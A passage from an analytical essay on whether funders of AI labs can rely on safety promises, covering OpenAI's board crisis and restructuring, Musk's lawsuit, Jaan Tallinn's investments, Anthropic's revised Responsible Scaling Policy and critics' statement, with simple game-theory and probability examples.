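Four years had not passed, so OpenAI could have said that most of the computing power was still to come. Once it dissolved the team, it could no longer say this. Nobody outside OpenAI had a right to see a schedule or usage logs, but a funder could have discovered the problem within a few months by asking for them. A lab has to keep usage logs anyway to run its data centres.

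### The attempt to remove Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Toner, Sutskever, the technologist Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. Toner later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch.

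OpenAI's investors had no formal power to act. The nonprofit's board controlled the profit-making arm they had invested in and owed them no duty to maximise profit. OpenAI had warned them to think of their money as something like a donation.

OpenAI's investors had plenty of power in practice when the board fired Altman. Microsoft had reportedly paid only part of the roughly $13 billion it had committed, and much of the rest was to come as computing power that OpenAI depended on. Microsoft also offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

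OpenAI's directors had the legal right to remove Altman and used it. They failed because they hadn't prepared for the aftermath. They gave staff almost no explanation, had no lasting replacement ready, and apparently hadn't asked how Microsoft would respond. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion. It also found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about product safety, had caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

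The episode shows that a funder can't judge the value of a board seat from the company's bylaws alone. The funder also needs to know who pays the staff, who supplies the chips, and whether those parties would accept the board's decision. The episode doesn't show what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous launch and published its evidence.

Ilya Sutskever put his doubts about Sam Altman in an email in 2017. Six years later, he gave OpenAI's independent directors a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. A funder who had seen the email could have asked for better protection while OpenAI was still small.

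### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a company that the nonprofit would no longer control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The final arrangement that October gave the nonprofit the power to appoint the company's directors, along with about 26% of its shares, then worth roughly $130 billion.

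Whether OpenAI kept its word to early donors depends on which promise they cared about. The nonprofit is far richer than they could have hoped, and it is still formally in charge. But investors' returns no longer have a cap, and the company competes for customers and money like any other. According to an article carried by ArcaMax, OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement in 2024.

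Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of taking his donations for a charity and using them to build a business. The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, the jury would have considered whether the co-founders misused Musk's donations and broke promises to him, but it first had to decide whether he had sued in time.

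On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury of nine took two hours to reject Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). As Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure, so no court has decided whether the founders deceived Musk.

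Musk had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). OpenAI's co-founders say he knew all along (PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). His conduct gives their claim some support, since he last contributed in 2020, the year after OpenAI set up its for-profit arm. Musk vowed to appeal. The judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the question was factual, DW reported.

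Musk also had a competing lab by the time he sued, and in 2017 he had wanted to run a for-profit OpenAI. These facts don't make the founders' assurances any more honest, but they do make his lawsuit a poor test of what an ordinary donor could recover, because OpenAI could use his old emails to answer his accusations.

OpenAI's first funders have little leverage now because they gave so little compared with what it has since raised. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Musk and Open Philanthropy together gave $68 million, or about $1 for every $1,800 raised in that round.

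### Tallinn's investments in DeepMind and Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, has backed AI labs because he fears them. He invested in DeepMind after its first funding round, came to own about 1% of it and sat on its board. In May 2021 he led Anthropic's $124 million first round.

Tallinn said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". He thought that if a lab was going to raise the money anyway, it should come from someone who wouldn't push for speed. He had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the beginning, because he welcomed a lab focused on safety but thought another competitor might speed everyone up.

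His argument holds only if the money is scarce or the investor's patience matters later. Tallinn has since said that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised as much without him, perhaps at a better price, though having sympathetic investors may have helped them recruit. An investor with a small share of a company also can't stop it from later taking money from less patient investors.

Tallinn declined a seat on Anthropic's board. In April 2026, he told Stephen Hsu, host of the podcast *Manifold*, that the seat would have been a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his concerns. Tallinn said that by 2026 each stakeholder had less and less of a voice as Anthropic grew, and that he couldn't make a company do something it didn't want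 to do.

Tallinn had given up on the strategy well before that. In 2023 Anthropic and the other labs he had funded declined to sign the institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He still considered Anthropic by far the most safety-conscious lab, but wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be building such systems. So he thinks he picked the right lab and still didn't get what he wanted from it. That is a more serious problem for a funder than picking the wrong one, because better judgment of people wouldn't have solved it.

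### What Anthropic's early investors remember

Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also cited personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Investors had good reason to expect Anthropic to behave differently from OpenAI.

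Several people remember an assurance that Anthropic would not advance the frontier, meaning the most capable AI available. Moskovitz, who also invested in the first round, came away from talking to Amodei believing that this was Anthropic's policy. The writer Gwern Branwen had the same impression after a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022. He thought Anthropic would train leading models for research but release only second-best ones, so that it would never be the one to escalate competition. Nishad Singh, an executive at FTX, reportedly also believed that Anthropic would not advance the frontier.

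For its first three years, Anthropic acted roughly as funders expected. Then in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed every competitor on common tests, and it has released many leading models since. Some employees have said that the company never explicitly committed to staying behind the frontier and was only describing its priorities at the time.

Anthropic's public statements from 2021 fit the employees' account better. When the company announced Tallinn's investment, Amodei said it aimed to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them. It expected to focus on research "in the immediate term". A careful reader could have seen that these statements left Anthropic free to sell leading models later.

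The investors' memories are still hard to dismiss, because people who had talked to Amodei separately reached the same conclusion. He may have described a plan and let them take it as a promise, he may have made a promise and changed his mind, or they may have heard what they hoped to hear. Crawford and Sobel's model would predict a vague conversation here, because a founder who wants money from cautious investors gains by seeming more cautious than he is.

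Moskovitz and the others apparently did nothing to guard against a misunderstanding. An investor could easily have emailed Anthropic after the meeting, setting out what they understood the policy to be and asking whether Anthropic agreed, how long the policy would last and whether investors would hear before it changed. A founder who had meant only to describe current priorities would then have had to say so.

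### The promise to pause

Anthropic made a more important promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy grouped models by how dangerous they could be and required stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

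Anyone could read the policy, which made it much better than a remembered conversation. But investors had no right to enforce it, and Anthropic's board could change it after consulting the company's trust.

On 24 February 2026 the board adopted a new version of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it calls nonbinding and grades its own progress towards them. It also issues risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. TIME reported that the company still promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

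Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in the announcement that accompanied it:

- The danger levels turned out to be hard to apply. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests can't show that the risk is high, and by the time slower laboratory studies finish, more powerful models are available.
- Governments had done less than it hoped, and American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
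- Some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the new system avoided tying the company to the mast. The image refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, which worked only because he couldn't get free once he wanted to.

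The trouble with measuring danger is the most convincing of Anthropic's reasons as a new discovery, because the company learned it by trying. The third reason was not new, since Anthropic says in the same announcement that it recognised from the beginning that it probably couldn't meet the later requirements alone, and that it hoped governments would be helping by then. A funder in 2023 could have asked what Anthropic would do if governments weren't helping.

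The policy had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says it complied by developing better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it switched them on in May 2025. It says the cost was reasonable. It gave up the promise before reaching the levels where keeping it could have been ruinous, which was at least more honest than waiting until then.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. The second conclusion goes too far. Suppose 50% of committed labs and 85% of uncommitted ones would have dropped the promise in these circumstances. Seeing a lab drop it then lowers the probability that the lab is committed, in the running example, from 30% to 20%. That is a real loss, but funders can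 still learn a good deal from what the lab does next.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a signed public attack on the company's reputation. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

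In *'Not a safe AI company'*, Constantin (2026) described the signatories as people who rarely agree about AI. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to stop the development of superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Oliver Hart, the economist behind the theory of incomplete contracts, also signed.

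The coalition is strikingly wide, but it doesn't amount to many independent judgments that Anthropic has abandoned safety. Some people may have signed because they want faster AI and think Anthropic supports too much regulation, and others because they want AI stopped and think it supports too little. A few of those involved also have ties to a competitor, xAI. Igor Babuschkin, who signed, co-founded the company, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised it.

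The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) criticises the gap between Anthropic's branding and its attempt to build self-improving AI. The gap exists, and Anthropic hardly hides it. Its prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan noted. The statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" doesn't fit the February change, which Anthropic announced with a long explanation. It fits some earlier, smaller edits to the policy better.

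Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company wants a "race to the top", in which it shows that a careful lab can succeed and others compete with it on safety. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, which is some evidence for this. But labs can also follow each other in weakening their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its own safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones, and Anthropic's change followed ten months later.

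Soares made a more demanding criticism in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He isn't certain that it is wrong to build a dangerous technology more safely than a competitor would, but he argues that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. A funder who doesn't share his view of the danger can still apply this standard, because it requires the lab to spend money and influence on getting everyone to slow down.

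Another critic, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, says that Anthropic's policies have always focused on distant catastrophes at the expense of present harms, such as criminals using Claude for fraud. Funders who prioritize different harms could therefore disagree about whether the same lab is "committed to safety".

### If competition moves every lab the same way

OpenAI's founders feared Google, Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI, and both labs ended up building the most powerful models they could. A sceptic would say that competition pushes any lab to do this, whoever runs it, and that funders waste their time looking for a committed one.

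Tallinn argued in his interview with Hsu that if one company slows down, it drops out of the race and the others continue. He said that Hassabis once planned to build a comfortable lead at DeepMind, then stop and use that lead to work on safety. The plan stopped working when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appeared, because people and ideas move between labs so easily that no lab stays far ahead. Jacob Coxon, an engineer who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused AI companies in general of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

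Suppose a committed lab would delay a worrying model 60% of the time when its nearest competitor is a year behind, and an uncommitted lab would do so 10% of the time. Backing the committed lab instead of the uncommitted one raises the chance of a delay by 50 percentage points. If the competitor is only a month behind, the figures might be 15% and 10%, so choosing correctly would raise the chance by only five points, even with a perfect test of commitment.

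Tallinn also suspects that competition for staff makes the labs' leaders sound alike. Researchers know that humans could lose control of AI, so a leader who admits this can recruit them more easily. Tallinn believes that many of these leaders are sincere, but a funder can't tell from their statements which ones are.

The argument is strong for a lab slowing down alone but weaker if the labs might slow down together. The table gives invented payoffs for two labs, each facing one competitor.

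| | Competitor slows down | Competitor races |
|---|---|---|
| Committed lab slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Committed lab races | 3 | 2 |
| Uncommitted lab slows down | 1 | 0 |
| Uncommitted lab races | 5 | 2 |

If the competitor races, the committed and uncommitted labs both race, because racing gives them a payoff of 2 and slowing down gives them 0. An observer can't tell the two labs apart in this situation, which is the one the sceptic describes. But if the competitor slowed down, the committed lab would slow down too (for a payoff of 4 rather than 3), while the uncommitted lab would race ahead (for 5 rather than 1). The committed lab would also welcome a law that slowed both it and its competitor, since its payoff would rise from 2 to 4, while the uncommitted lab would fight the law because its payoff would fall from 2 to 1.

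A funder who accepts the sceptic's argument should therefore look at how labs respond to rules that would bind everyone. Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2024 it asked California's legislature to weaken SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, and then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, which became law. A lab's support for a rule is good evidence only if the rule would burden the lab at least as much as its competitors, because a leading company can use regulation to hold back smaller ones.

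Labs also still behave differently when they act alone. Anthropic accepted a government blacklisting over limits on military use that OpenAI and xAI didn't insist on. Tallinn called Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview the first serious counterexample to his view that companies won't restrain themselves, and hoped it would relieve some of the pressure on other labs. These differences concern how a lab sells its models and who gets them first. No leading lab has yet stopped training more powerful models while its competitors carried on, which is what the most worried funders would want to see.

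Even a lab committed to safety adds to the competition. If Anthropic pushed OpenAI and Google to move faster, its backers may have increased the danger even if they were right to trust its founders. Nobody can measure this effect well, because OpenAI and Google would have competed with each other anyway.

### Telling a justified change from a broken promise

A sensible lab will sometimes revise its commitments, because keeping a safeguard that turns out to be useless just to seem consistent makes nobody safer. Anthropic said from the beginning that it would revise its policy as it learned more, and its defenders can fairly say that changing a commitment because of new facts isn't the same as breaking it.

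A lab can always find a new fact to explain why it changed a commitment, such as a competitor's release or a government's failure to act. A funder who sees only the change and the explanation has little basis for judging whether the change was justified. The best time to agree on what would justify a change is before the funder gives the money, when neither side knows which facts will turn up.

A funder could ask the lab to write down which events would allow it to drop the promise, what evidence would show that one had happened, and who would decide. The table applies these questions to the promises in this section.

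| Promise | Reasons for a change that the lab had written down | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stays a nonprofit | None | OpenAI's board |
| OpenAI gives superalignment 20% of its 2023 computing power | None, and no yearly schedule | OpenAI's executives |
| Anthropic stays behind the frontier | None, and the promise itself is in dispute | Anthropic's leaders |
| Anthropic pauses if its safeguards fall behind | From 2024, a competitor passing a danger level without equivalent safeguards and posing a serious risk | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust |

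Only Anthropic's pause commitment gave the public anything to check. Judged by that commitment, the February change was partly justified, because the board was supposed to decide and competition was one of the reasons. But the written exception required a specific competitor to have passed a specific level, and Anthropic instead relied on general competition, slow governments and unclear tests. Anthropic had also said it might lower its safeguards in that situation, which is a smaller step than replacing the whole system.

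A funder can learn more from a dropped promise if there is a written list of events that would lead a lab to drop it. Suppose the funder initially sees a 30% chance that a lab is committed. There is a 40% chance that a listed event occurs, in which case every lab drops the promise. If no listed event occurs, 10% of committed labs and 50% of uncommitted ones drop it anyway. Overall, 46% of committed labs and 70% of uncommitted ones drop the promise, so a funder without the list would lower the chance that this lab is committed from 30% to 22%. A funder with the list would keep it at 30% if a listed event had occurred and lower it to 8% if none had.

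The list of exceptions will be useless if it is too broad. If a lab can drop a promise whenever it is under competitive pressure, it has promised very little, because it is always under that pressure. The funder should ask how likely each exception is to apply within the next two years. If the lab insists on a broad exception, it has at least been frank, and the funder can give the promise little weight.

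The person who decides should not gain from the decision. A chief executive with shares in the lab is a bad choice, and so is a director whom the chief executive can replace. An outside evaluator could rule on whether a listed event has happened, and the board could then decide how to respond. If the lab promised to pause, for example, the evaluator might have to confirm that a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model without the promised safeguards.

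No list will cover everything, so the lab also needs a way to respond to unforeseen events. It could make an unlisted change after giving funders 60 days' notice and publishing its reasons, and any funder who disagreed could then withhold money not yet paid. Open Philanthropy's grant, at $10 million a year, could have worked this way. A small funder may not get such terms alone, but several asking for the same terms might, particularly while the lab still needs their money.

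Funders should also keep their correspondence with a lab and act quickly if the lab hints that it is reconsidering a promise. They can write back to ask whether the promise still stands, and get legal advice if the answer is no. Musk had the emails, but the jury decided he had waited too long to sue.
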